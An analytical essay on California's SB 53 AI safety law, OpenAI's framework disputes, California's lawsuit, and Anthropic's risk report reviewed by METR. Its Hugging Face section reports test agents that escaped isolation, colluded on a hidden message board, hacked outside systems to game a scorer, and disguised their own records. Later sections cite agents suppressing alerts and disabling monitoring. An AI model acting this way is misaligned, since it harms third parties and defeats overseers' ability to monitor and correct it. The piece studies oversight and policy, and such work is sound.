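The public sees much less of what happens inside the companies. Every three months, large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. A developer may instead choose "another reasonable schedule" and notify the office in writing. The summaries are confidential and exempt from California's public records law.

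Developers must report a critical safety incident to the same office within 15 days of discovering it, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, and death or injury resulting from stolen or altered model weights or from loss of control. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Few of the incidents that worry safety researchers would meet this definition, as the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face later showed.

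The whistleblower provisions are stronger than the reporting rules. Employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents may tell the Attorney General, a federal authority or a senior colleague if they have reasonable cause to believe the company has violated the act or poses a "specific and substantial danger" to the public. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. If an employee shows that such a report contributed to a dismissal, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed that person anyway. Failing to follow the published framework violates the act, so employees can report it, as Anthropic had proposed.

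### Binding promises with no minimum

SB 53 makes a company's promises enforceable but lets the company decide what to promise. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, the watchdog group behind the complaints, told Fortune that it is "totally up to them to choose what the rules are".

Suppose two companies each plan to release a model that scores 67% on DualChem, Scale's set of chemistry questions. The first has promised in its framework not to release any model scoring above 60% without a filter that blocks dangerous chemistry requests. The second has promised "appropriate" safeguards. If both release their models without the filter, the first company has broken the law and the second probably hasn't, although the public faces the same risk from each. The first company could have avoided the violation by raising its limit to 70% beforehand.

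A company that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Nobody has to approve the change, and the act sets no standard for the justification. The act also doesn't clearly require the company to publish the change before its next release, so a company could arguably rewrite a safeguard, deploy a model under the new wording, and publish the change and its justification up to a month later.

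The act improves on the voluntary system because California's Attorney General can take a large developer to court. Companies must also publicly record each material weakening of their safety frameworks. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, how they manage it, or whether they follow their framework, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith.

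The good-faith exception covers only a company's statements. The separate penalty for failing to comply with a framework has no such exception, so a company that honestly misread its own framework could still be liable for violating it.

### The February complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The act's first test came about five weeks after it took effect, when OpenAI released a coding model called GPT-5.3-Codex. In its *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card*, OpenAI said this was the first launch it was treating as "High" capability in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. It said it had no definitive evidence that the model reached that level, but it couldn't rule this out, so it treated the model as if it had.

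The Preparedness Framework called for special safeguards to stop models with high cyber risk from deceiving their operators, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they can do. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without these safeguards. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reports that OpenAI called the wording "ambiguous" and said the group had misread it. OpenAI said the safeguards were necessary only when high cyber risk was combined with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. It had given this reading in the system card and did not think the model had that ability.

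The complaint raises one question about language and another about measurement. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, wrote that the documents' language did not look ambiguous to him. Encode was one of SB 53's sponsors and is not neutral, but OpenAI's explanation has a weakness that doesn't depend on Calvin's reading. The company published its clarification alongside the model, and The Midas Project argued that if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before releasing the model.

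On OpenAI's own reading, its legal duty depended on long-range autonomy, a capability it acknowledged it had no definitive way to assess. It relied on proxy tests, supported by its internal experts' judgement. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the framework's second version, had listed long-range autonomy among the "research categories", capabilities OpenAI was still studying.

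OpenAI also handled the two uncertainties differently. It assumed the model was highly capable at cyberattacks even though it lacked proof. For autonomy, it lacked a reliable test and accepted proxy evidence that the model fell short. The system card described a model that could take on "long-running tasks that involve research, tool use, and complex execution" and that a user could steer along the way. This is close enough to long-range autonomy that the more cautious assumption would have been reasonable, even if it isn't necessarily the same thing.

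The case shows that a disclosure law does not entirely avoid the problem of missing evaluation methods. A court can enforce a promise such as "we will run this test before release" without much science, but to enforce "we will add safeguards if the model is sufficiently autonomous", it needs a way to tell whether the model meets that condition.

Only the Attorney General can bring the case. A representative told Nolan that the office was committed to enforcing the state's laws but would not confirm or deny any investigation. No court appears to have ruled on this complaint or the later one.

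### The missing risk tiers

On 28 May 2026 OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a document for regulators. The company identifies it as its frontier AI framework under the California act and also uses it for the European Union's code of practice. It covers cyber offence, chemical and other mass-casualty weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of control, and sets out tiers of model capability, of which Tier 3 is the most dangerous.

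OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full model in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) reports that the company published no tier for any of them. The system cards had no sections on the four categories. The Midas Project was most concerned about loss of control, because OpenAI had disclosed in July that its models had escaped a test environment.

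OpenAI again said it was "confident" in its compliance. It had assessed the models under the older Preparedness Framework, which it called "the foundation" of its approach, and had given Astra the highest rating for cybersecurity, "Critical". The company said the newer document explains how those practices fit particular legal requirements.

The text of the framework partly supports each side. Its wording is looser than Fortune's account, which suggests that OpenAI plainly committed to assign every new model a tier in all four categories, with fixed safeguards for each tier. OpenAI writes that it estimates risks using tiers "where appropriate and practicable", and it never attaches particular safeguards to particular tiers. It has not defined any tiers for harmful manipulation.

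But OpenAI also writes that it reviews the tiers for each category when deciding whether to accept the remaining risk. It promises to document the results of its assessments in the reports that the California act requires, and the act requires those reports to summarise a company's assessments under its framework and their results. If OpenAI assigned a tier, it is hard to see why a summary of the results would omit it. If it did not, it has to explain why assigning one was inappropriate or impracticable for three releases in a row.

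The force of the complaint varies by category, because OpenAI copied some of the new tiers almost word for word from the older framework:

| Risk category | Tiers in the new framework | What the older framework tells a reader |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Three | A "Critical" rating corresponds to Tier 3 |
| Chemical and biological weapons | Three | A "High" rating corresponds to Tier 2 |
| Harmful manipulation | None defined | Nothing, but there is no tier to publish |
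| Loss of control | Three, mostly "exploratory" | Only AI self-improvement has a counterpart |

The omission matters little for cyber offence, because anyone with both documents can work out that Astra is in Tier 3. The complaint is also weak for manipulation. But for loss of control, readers can't infer the tier, and it matters which one applies. Tier 2 describes a model that can do the sustained work of a human expert and reliably evade detection, even when monitors read its reasoning. At Tier 3, monitoring can no longer reliably detect or rule out an escape from human control.

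The Astra system card did discuss human control and described real-time monitoring for misaligned behaviour, according to Capital's *OpenAI, acuzată că a încălcat de mai multe ori legea AI*, a Romanian account of the Fortune report. The change log in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) shows that the company also updated the alignment section on 9 September, adding that an absence of observed failures did not establish that the model was reliable. This information is useful, arguably more so than a tier number from one to three. But without the tier, outsiders cannot tell whether the monitoring is what OpenAI thinks a model of that kind needs.

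I think The Midas Project has the stronger argument on loss of control, based on the two texts read together rather than on either side's motives.

### Whether the promises became vaguer

OpenAI now has two safety documents, and only the newer one is its declared framework under SB 53. OpenAI (2026), which announces the new framework, describes the older Preparedness Framework as including practices that "go beyond current legal requirements". OpenAI can therefore argue that the older promises are voluntary. The safeguard clause behind the February complaint is in the older document, so a similar complaint today would first have to overcome that argument. OpenAI would still be liable for misleading statements about how it manages catastrophic risk, whichever document they concerned.

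The new, binding framework is stronger than the Preparedness Framework on some points. In the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI defined "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The new framework uses California's figures of 50 people and $1 billion, so it covers much smaller disasters. It also adds manipulation, addresses loss of control more fully, and commits OpenAI to reassess the whole framework at least once a year.

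The operative promises in OpenAI's framework leave it discretion. OpenAI "may" seek input from external experts, and it tailors safeguards "as appropriate". It promises not to deploy a model until the remaining risk is within "acceptable levels", which it does not define. The company's legal department oversees updates to the framework, which is normal for a compliance document and also what critics of disclosure laws would predict.

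The new framework is also narrower on unreleased models, since it applies to models that OpenAI has deployed externally but only "in some cases" to internal ones. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI must put safeguards in place before it can continue developing a model that reaches the Critical cyber level. Calvin and Johnston told Fortune (2026) in July that the models behind the Hugging Face attack seemed to have reached that level already. In August OpenAI announced that Astra had reached the Critical level, and paused some internal work until it had better security.

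This does not prove that legal liability made OpenAI vaguer. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had already described the older document as one that "isn't much of a commitment", partly because it left open so much about the required level of assurance. The new framework also has to satisfy European rules, which may explain some of its structure. Still, OpenAI wrote it after a watchdog had used a fairly specific clause against the company, and it contains few clauses that anyone could use in the same way.

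Anthropic separated its documents earlier, in December 2025, when it published a Frontier Compliance Framework for the California act and kept its older Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary policy. The compliance framework covers cyberattacks, weapons, sabotage by AI systems and loss of control, and it uses capability tiers. But Anthropic's best-known promise, its pause pledge, was in the voluntary policy rather than the document that California can enforce. Anthropic dropped the pledge when it rewrote that policy in early 2026.

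Two companies are a small sample, but both responded to SB 53, which binds them to their framework, by writing a separate framework for the law. The act allows this, and the separation leaves their more ambitious commitments about as easy to withdraw as before.

### Ten minutes of revenue

Penalties depend on severity and are capped at $1 million per violation. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, which is $1 million about every eleven minutes.

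The act does not explain how to count violations, so the total depends on how a court counts them. Three violations would cost at most $3 million, or about half an hour of revenue. If a court counted each missing tier separately, the three categories that have tiers, across three releases, would make nine violations and a maximum of $9 million, or a little over an hour and a half of revenue. For a company just above the law's $500 million revenue threshold, a single maximum penalty is about 17 hours of revenue, so the fixed cap is largest relative to revenue for the smallest companies the law covers.

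Complying can cost far more than the fine. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, quotes OpenAI as saying that stronger security for training and evaluation had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". A company that considered only the fine would often do better to pay it. But in a lawsuit the state could also seek internal documents, and customers would notice a finding that the company had broken its own safety rules. Those risks probably deter companies more than the fine does, but they depend on the Attorney General being willing to sue.

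### How the law might change

SB 53 has no sunset clause. Each year, starting by 1 January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the act's definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. The legislature then decides. These definitions determine who has to make safety commitments, and the act gives no agency a similar duty to recommend what those commitments should contain.

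Lawmakers also prepared for federal rules. In his signing statement, quoted in the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, Newsom defended state action "in the absence of a comprehensive federal framework". The Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident-reporting requirements are equivalent to California's or stricter. A developer can then choose to follow the federal requirements instead, but violating them also violates the state act, so California can enforce federal guidance that is otherwise voluntary. The arrangement covers only incident reporting, and the office must withdraw the designation if the federal requirements become weaker than the state's.

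SB 53 gives way if Congress overrides state law. The act itself overrides rules on catastrophic risk from frontier developers that California's cities and counties have adopted since the start of 2025. Critics of interim laws fear that Congress will do the same to state laws on a larger scale.

In August 2026, a month after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI made the first prominent request to strengthen SB 53, an act it had lobbied against. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company wanted California to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. OpenAI also wanted stronger cybersecurity throughout development.

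This counts somewhat against the entrenchment argument, because a leading company asked for a stronger law even though a weak one was already in place. But the request followed a public failure, and OpenAI was already paying for much of what it wanted the law to require. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the change could create a "moat" against smaller competitors, but acknowledged that the protections might also be necessary. The proposals as reported would not set a minimum for safety frameworks, a gap that both Midas Project complaints exposed.

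Ziosi, Singer and colleagues (2026) give the fullest assessment of the act so far in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report published in November. They call SB 53 "a critical first step" that should not be the last. They think California needs better capacity to evaluate models, enough information about serious incidents, and a plan for AI systems that take over AI research. They treat the level of detail in safety frameworks as an open question of implementation. They also expect California's choices now to shape how it manages these risks "for years to come", an effect that critics call entrenchment.

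Scott Singer, the report's lead writer, also worked on the California report that proposed the law's approach. One member of the writing group has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, another has joined Anthropic, and an adviser has moved to OpenAI. These people know the law well, but they also have reasons to see it as a promising start.

Their description of the approach as "trust but verify" also fits the act better on trust than on verification. State officials can review incident reports and confidential summaries, and the Attorney General can sue, but the act does not provide for routine inspection of models or test results. So far, a small nonprofit, the Midas Project, has done the public checking of OpenAI's promises by comparing the company's published documents. It has no way to find out whether OpenAI ever assigned Astra a tier for loss of control.

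## The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face as a test of incident reporting

The Midas Project could compare OpenAI's published documents, but outsiders can't see a failure that happens inside a company while it tests an unreleased model. California relies on SB 53's incident-reporting duty to learn about such failures. OpenAI had a serious failure of this kind six months after the duty took effect.

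In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, and had reduced their usual safeguards for the test. It intended the agents to work separately and without access to the open internet, but they got around both restrictions and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts shared AI models and datasets. The fullest independent account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group. It reports that roughly 1,200 agents talked to each other on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

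Nobody at OpenAI told the agents to attack Hugging Face. Many had received tasks that were accidentally impossible, and they were looking for ways to cheat. METR concluded that they mainly wanted to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked. The damage seems to have been limited. Hugging Face said the agents had accessed only five customer datasets, all apparently connected with tests of this kind, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*.

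### Who knew what, and when

Hugging Face told the public about the attack before OpenAI realised that its own agents were responsible. Most of the dates up to 21 July come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on 26 August.

| Date in 2026 | Who learned something | What they learned | How |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team inside OpenAI | An agent was using a message board and reaching the internet | Its own observation |
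| 5 July | OpenAI's security team | A shared internal service had failed and had security holes | Internal incident response |
| 16 July | The public | An AI agent had attacked Hugging Face | Hugging Face's statement |
| 19–20 July | OpenAI's security team | OpenAI's agents were responsible | An automatic alert, then an investigation |
| 21 July | Hugging Face and the public | The same | OpenAI's notice and public statement |
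| Early August | The public | Agents had also misbehaved in training and broken into OpenAI's own systems | OpenAI's talk at Black Hat, a security conference |
| 26 August | The public | The warning signs in May, and how the agents had reasoned and cooperated | Reports by OpenAI and METR |
| From September | California's Attorney General | OpenAI had lost control of agents more than 80 times | A state investigation |
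| 16 November | The public | The figure of more than 80 | The state's lawsuit |

OpenAI went public quickly, a day after it made the connection, but its first account left out a good deal. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) described the test environment as "highly isolated" and explained the attack as an attempt to get test solutions. It fairly called these findings preliminary, but it didn't mention that some of its staff had seen an agent using the message board in late May. OpenAI later acknowledged that the leaders who handled the 5 July incident didn't know about the board. Evaluations resumed after repairs, and by 8 July the agents had built a new board.

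Outsiders pressed OpenAI for more details. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions on 23 July, and that on 24 July the company promised a technical report without giving a date. On 25 July Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, called for "radical transparency" and asked OpenAI to release the details for others to study, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. On 28 July OpenAI added that its agents had used four accounts on four other services. The next day Reuters reported that the agents had also compromised a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, according to Branch (2026), in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight*. It's hard to say how much the pressure achieved, because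 OpenAI had promised from the start to publish more.

METR had unusually good access, but OpenAI set the terms. Two METR staff and the Redwood researcher spent six days at the company between 29 July and 16 August, and worked from about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning. OpenAI limited the inquiry to events between 26 June and 13 July, which excluded the warning signs in May, the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own research systems, and the company's response and planned fixes. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information, although METR reported that there were no redactions important to the conclusions other than those noted in the text.

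METR also wrote that, while drafting, it had been conscious that a harsh experience might discourage other developers from inviting investigators in, and that this had influenced some of its judgement calls, but it stood by its findings. A reader commenting on the forum version, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, wanted investigators to have the access and independence of the US agency that investigates plane crashes, with a law to compel companies that refuse.

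### Whether SB 53 required a report

SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident, and three of them depend on how much harm followed. In the text that AGORA reproduces, unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights counts only if it "results in death or bodily injury", and loss of control of a model has a similar condition. OpenAI lost control of its agents, but no account of the attack reports that anyone was injured or that the agents took model weights.

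Harm from a "catastrophic risk" also counts, and the agents' conduct fits part of that definition well, because they carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evaded their developer's control. The act counts intangible property, so the damage could include stolen data. But five datasets and some login credentials fall far short of the $1 billion in losses that the definition requires unless more than 50 people are killed or seriously injured. A lawyer might argue that a catastrophic risk can materialise on a small scale, but the $1 billion figure would then serve very little purpose.

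Legislators chose these limits when they amended the bill to reduce certain categories of incident "to those that actually result in harm", according to the California Legislature's analysis. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* identifies stolen weights and loss of control as the categories that gained the injury condition. Without that condition, OpenAI would have had to report the July attack as a loss of control.

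The remaining type of incident is deception aimed at a developer's controls or monitoring, which can count even if no one is injured. It counts only if it occurs outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior" and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. METR found deception by agents, which researched ways to falsify the records of their own actions. About 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated contained steps that an agent had successfully disguised, all on a small scale.

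OpenAI could reply that the agents were trying to fool a scorer, not the people supervising them. METR's findings support this, and it would be a good reply if a court decided that a scorer is not a form of monitoring. But a human supervisor would read the same records as the scorer, so disguising a step hides it from both.

The exception for evaluations offers OpenAI only limited help. The agents were taking part in an evaluation, but OpenAI had designed it to elicit hacking of assigned targets, not deception of OpenAI. Some of the earlier misconduct took place in training runs, which are not evaluations.

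There are arguments on both sides about whether the risk required a report. OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot" and wrote that its models were reaching a level that "could allow for real loss of control". But the agents had a narrow aim, and the act concerns disasters that injure dozens of people or cost a billion dollars. A cautious company would probably have filed a report, though the state would have had trouble punishing one that didn't.

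No report to California's Office of Emergency Services about the attack is publicly known. OpenAI may have filed one without the public knowing, because the act exempts these reports from the state's public records law. If it treated 20 July as the date of discovery, it had until 4 August to file. In September Politico quoted the Attorney General, Rob Bonta, as saying that his office had been "engaged with this incident since the start", according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), though he could have meant informal contact. Hugging Face could also have reported the attack, since members of the public may do so, but the Office of Emergency Services only has to review reports from developers.

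The state might not have learned much from a report filed on time. The act requires a report to give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. A developer that learns more later may amend its report but doesn't have to. By 4 August, METR had made only the first of its three visits to OpenAI.

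METR thinks disclosures should contain far more, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. It wants to know which models were involved, what safeguards were active, how the agents' reasoning developed, and whether they deceived people or colluded. It also wants investigators to trace the behaviour to its cause in training and check that the developer's fixes address that cause. METR accepts that this could take weeks or months, and suggests narrower early inquiries to establish the basic facts. SB 53 requires something like these early inquiries, but not the full investigation.

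### California's lawsuit

Other states had already demanded answers from OpenAI. In August, Pennsylvania announced that it had joined a coalition of 15 doing so (Pennsylvania Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, 2026). Bonta opened a formal investigation in September and subpoenaed the company. On 16 November he sued OpenAI's foundation and its public benefit corporation in San Francisco Superior Court.

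The suit makes two claims, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). The first is under California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state alleges that OpenAI misled people about how safely it develops and tests models, and let its agents enter other organisations' systems without permission. The second is that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, because the potential harm to businesses, institutions and internet users outweighs the social value of testing unsafely. Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Lecher, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*, 2026).

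The complaint cites OpenAI's own statement to the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. That figure is not a count of successful attacks. The state's allegations, which remain unproven, include incidents involving a public store of software code, non-public data on Australian government websites, and the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia.

One alleged case happened after OpenAI had tightened its security. On 20 September an agent escaped its test environment during a training run and reached an outside chatbot. OpenAI detected this within minutes, according to the complaint, but the run continued for another two hours before human reviewers stepped in. In August OpenAI had written that staff who received its most severe alerts should pause the activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false. If the September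 alert was in that class, OpenAI missed its deadline by an hour and a half within a month of announcing it, but the alert may have been less severe.

Bonta wants the court to order changes, including monitoring systems and secure test environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). The state also seeks any profits from the alleged misconduct and civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the penalties against the two OpenAI entities would total $400,000, less than half of SB 53's maximum for a single violation. The total could be much larger if the court counted each misleading statement separately. The court order and the loss of profits would probably matter more to OpenAI than the penalties.

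OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri told CBS News that every major AI lab had found the same problem and that the suit seemed to single OpenAI out (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). He pointed to the company's "extensive and transparent effort" to understand the problem since July. The state disputes that OpenAI has been transparent, and Bonta's office said the company had not answered its detailed questions about other incidents (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026).

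### Why Bonta used older laws

None of the press accounts of the complaint mentions a claim under SB 53, the law California passed specifically to regulate companies like OpenAI. SB 53 could still enter the case indirectly, because the Unfair Competition Law covers "unlawful" practices, which can include breaches of other statutes. Bonta hasn't publicly explained his choice of claims, but the text of SB 53 suggests some reasons.

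A claim that OpenAI failed to report the attack would depend on how the uncertainties in the deception clause are resolved. A claim that it broke its own safety framework would be harder to make because the framework covers internal models only "in some cases", and the model mainly responsible was internal. SB 53's ban on misleading statements covers only statements about catastrophic risk and the framework, and it has a good-faith exception.

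The main difficulty is that Bonta's complaint is about unsafe testing, and SB 53 sets no minimum for how safely a company must test. The older laws don't set a technical minimum either, but they let a judge decide whether conduct was unfair or whether its risks outweighed its value. A court may therefore have to judge whether a developer's safeguards were adequate before any standards body has agreed how to assess them. Litigation is slower than regulation and comes after the harm, but a court can order the developer to change its practice.

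The disclosures helped the state build its case. *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that Bonta cited OpenAI's own announcement in October that internally deployed agents could suppress alerts and disable monitoring, as well as a company research report that found more capable models are harder to supervise.

This is useful for enforcement, but a company that saw OpenAI's published failures cited in a complaint might decide to disclose less voluntarily. A broad legal duty to report would weaken that incentive, since staying silent would be illegal. SB 53's duty is too narrow to weaken it much.

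### What companies and legislators did next

Anthropic disclosed in July that its Claude models had also broken out of test environments and got into three outside organisations, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. This supports Pusateri's point that OpenAI is not alone, but other companies' failures don't show that OpenAI's testing was adequate.

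In August, OpenAI asked for SB 53 to be strengthened with a legal duty to monitor models in training and evaluation. This duty would have covered a gap in the company's own monitoring. OpenAI already had software that checked its models' reasoning for signs of misconduct, but had not run it on these evaluations. It estimates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

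The proposal also defines an incident better than the act does. OpenAI's test is whether a model's conduct could breach an outside organisation's security and expose confidential data. The July attack easily meets this test, which does not require anyone to be hurt. But in the wording that Engadget quotes, OpenAI asked for a duty to monitor for such conduct, not a duty to report it to the state.

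In September, OpenAI offered a voluntary disclosure framework, which Pusateri described to the Associated Press as a way to identify when agents act against the company's instructions or goals. California alleges that by the time it sued in November, OpenAI had publicly reported 27 loss-of-control incidents, about a third of the number it had given investigators. The gap may be innocent, since some cases may have been trivial and OpenAI was still reviewing its models' past activity. But under a voluntary framework, the company decides which cases to publish, and nobody outside can check the rest.

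State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, also proposed a voluntary measure. On 4 September he and the legislators behind New York's and Illinois's AI safety laws asked the leading companies to negotiate a pact on the pace of development, with independent verification. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) quotes them saying the technology was likely to advance faster than "the current speed of government action". They did not present the pact as a replacement for legislation.

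### Whether disclosure worked

By the end of August the public had a detailed account of how the attack happened, something Microsoft never provided for Bing Chat's threats in 2023. In October NIST and two US security agencies issued practices for handling incidents of this kind. Supporters of disclosure expect evidence to inform guidance in this way, although it isn't clear how much the agencies relied on OpenAI's and METR's reports.

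SB 53 had little visible part in any of this. Hugging Face published as the victim, OpenAI published voluntarily, METR investigated by invitation, and the state sued under laws it already had. The act may have had some influence, since a misleading statement about catastrophic risk could now cost OpenAI a penalty, but outsiders can't tell whether it did.

The attack was also an easy case for disclosure, because its victim noticed it and was willing to talk. More than 50 of the cases OpenAI described to investigators were still not public in mid-November. The state learned of them through an investigation it opened because of the Hugging Face attack, and it might not have known to ask without such a victim.

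California could fix much of this without waiting for agreed safety standards. Whether an agent entered someone else's system without permission is a question of fact, so the law could require developers to report every such entry to the state and to the system's owner. That rule might not cover the 20 September escape, in which the agent reached an outside chatbot that may have been open to anyone. Requiring reports of every escape would cover it, but a state office would also have to read a large number of minor cases.

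No such amendment appears to have passed by early December. From 1 January 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must send the legislature and the governor a yearly anonymised summary of the incidents it has reviewed. If OpenAI decided that the July attack fell outside the definition, the attack could be missing from the first summary.

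## Anthropic's risk report and METR's review of it

A risk report is a developer's argument about what could go wrong next, whereas incident reports describe what already has. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report is 186 pages long. METR, the nonprofit that investigated the Hugging Face attack, reviewed two of its sections with access to material that Anthropic withheld from the public. METR agreed that the risk covered in each section was low, but it thought the report's argument on misalignment fell far short of establishing this. It also found that Anthropic had understated how much AI was speeding up its research.

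### A report under the company's own policy

SB 53 does not require companies to publish regular reports on the risk from all their models, and no other US law in force in August appears to have required this either.

Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) described Anthropic's first risk report, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, as practice for duties that the company's Responsible Scaling Policy might later impose. They rated the risk from misalignment as very low but not fully negligible. Under version 3 of that policy, adopted in early 2026, a risk report is due every three to six months. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz calls the policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments", because Anthropic can change it whenever it likes. The company could therefore stop publishing risk reports without breaking California law. While it does publish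 them, SB 53's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk should apply to their contents.

### The argument about misalignment

The August report covers misalignment, AI that automates research, and chemical and biological weapons. The contents pages of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lay out the misalignment argument as eight claims, which in plainer words are:

1. The models are unlikely to have strong abilities that they hide from testers.
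2. The misalignment that Anthropic knows about will probably do little harm.
3. Severe misalignment that affects everything a model does, and that Anthropic has missed, is very unlikely.
4. Severe misalignment that appears only in some circumstances may have escaped notice, but the expected harm is low.
5. Safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from the misalignment in claims 2 and 4.
6. Safeguards are only "somewhat likely" to prevent one from the misalignment in claim 3.
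7. Anthropic has considered enough of the ways in which things could go wrong.
8. The risk that somebody deliberately builds a misaligned model is low.

Because the safeguards are weakest against hidden, pervasive misalignment, the argument depends heavily on claim 3. Anthropic supports that claim with its experience of earlier models, experiments with training designed to be adversarial, a review of how it trained these models, and tests of their behaviour. It thinks the experiments and the training review each show only that hidden misalignment is "somewhat unlikely", so much of the support for claim 3 has to come from the behavioural tests.

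How much a clean result lowers the estimated chance of hidden misalignment depends on how often those tests would expose it. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the chance is 20% before testing, and the tests would expose hidden misalignment 90% of the time and never raise a false alarm. A clean result then lowers the chance to about 2.4%. If the tests would expose it only half the time, a clean result lowers the chance to about 11%.

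A model that recognises a test and behaves well until it ends would lower the detection rate in this way. Anthropic lists this among the report's limitations. Mowshowitz reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI found more signs of test awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra.

Anthropic rated the overall risk from misalignment "low", up from "very low" in its previous report. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company raised the rating after recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests, although it thought its own arguments "likely still support a designation of 'very low'". The caution is sensible, but a reader can't tell what would move the rating to "moderate", because Anthropic chose a higher rating than its arguments suggested.

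Anthropic also had Claude Mythos 5 review the assessment, with access to internal messages, documents and code. Mythos 5 was one of the two main models the assessment covered, so it was checking an argument about whether it could itself be trusted.

Much of the value of Anthropic's report is in facts that don't depend on a rating. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary by a security blogger, highlights an eleven-month gap, which Anthropic had not noticed earlier, in a filter against chemical and biological misuse. The Next Web's headline puts the number of unfiltered contractor chats at 133 million. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists other disclosures, including direct training on misaligned behaviour during a production run and a case of unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources. A regulator could act on any of these without an agreed way to measure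 misalignment.

### Why METR agreed that the risk was low

METR published its review of the misalignment section on 20 October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, call the work "relatively lightweight". They based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could judge the company's argument but not examine its systems. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, but redacted nothing. METR made small changes after feedback and kept all its conclusions.

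METR's best guess was that the risk from Anthropic's models in July had indeed been low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. It gave much less credit to the company's safeguards and alignment training, on which most of Anthropic's eight claims depend. Limited capability is a good reason for a low rating only until the models improve, and Anthropic was already training successors to the July models.

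METR's review called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". METR also lacked confidence that its own methods would have detected a higher risk, so its agreement with the report's risk assessment is fairly weak evidence.

METR had come to a similar view in May about a different part of Anthropic's February report. Anthropic had argued that its models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development, relying partly on a survey of how its staff used them. METR (2026) found the sample too small, the questions too coarse and the framing unhelpful, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". Anthropic also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on the report's evidence alone, but agreed because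 its own tests supported it and there was no public sign that the model had automated a field.

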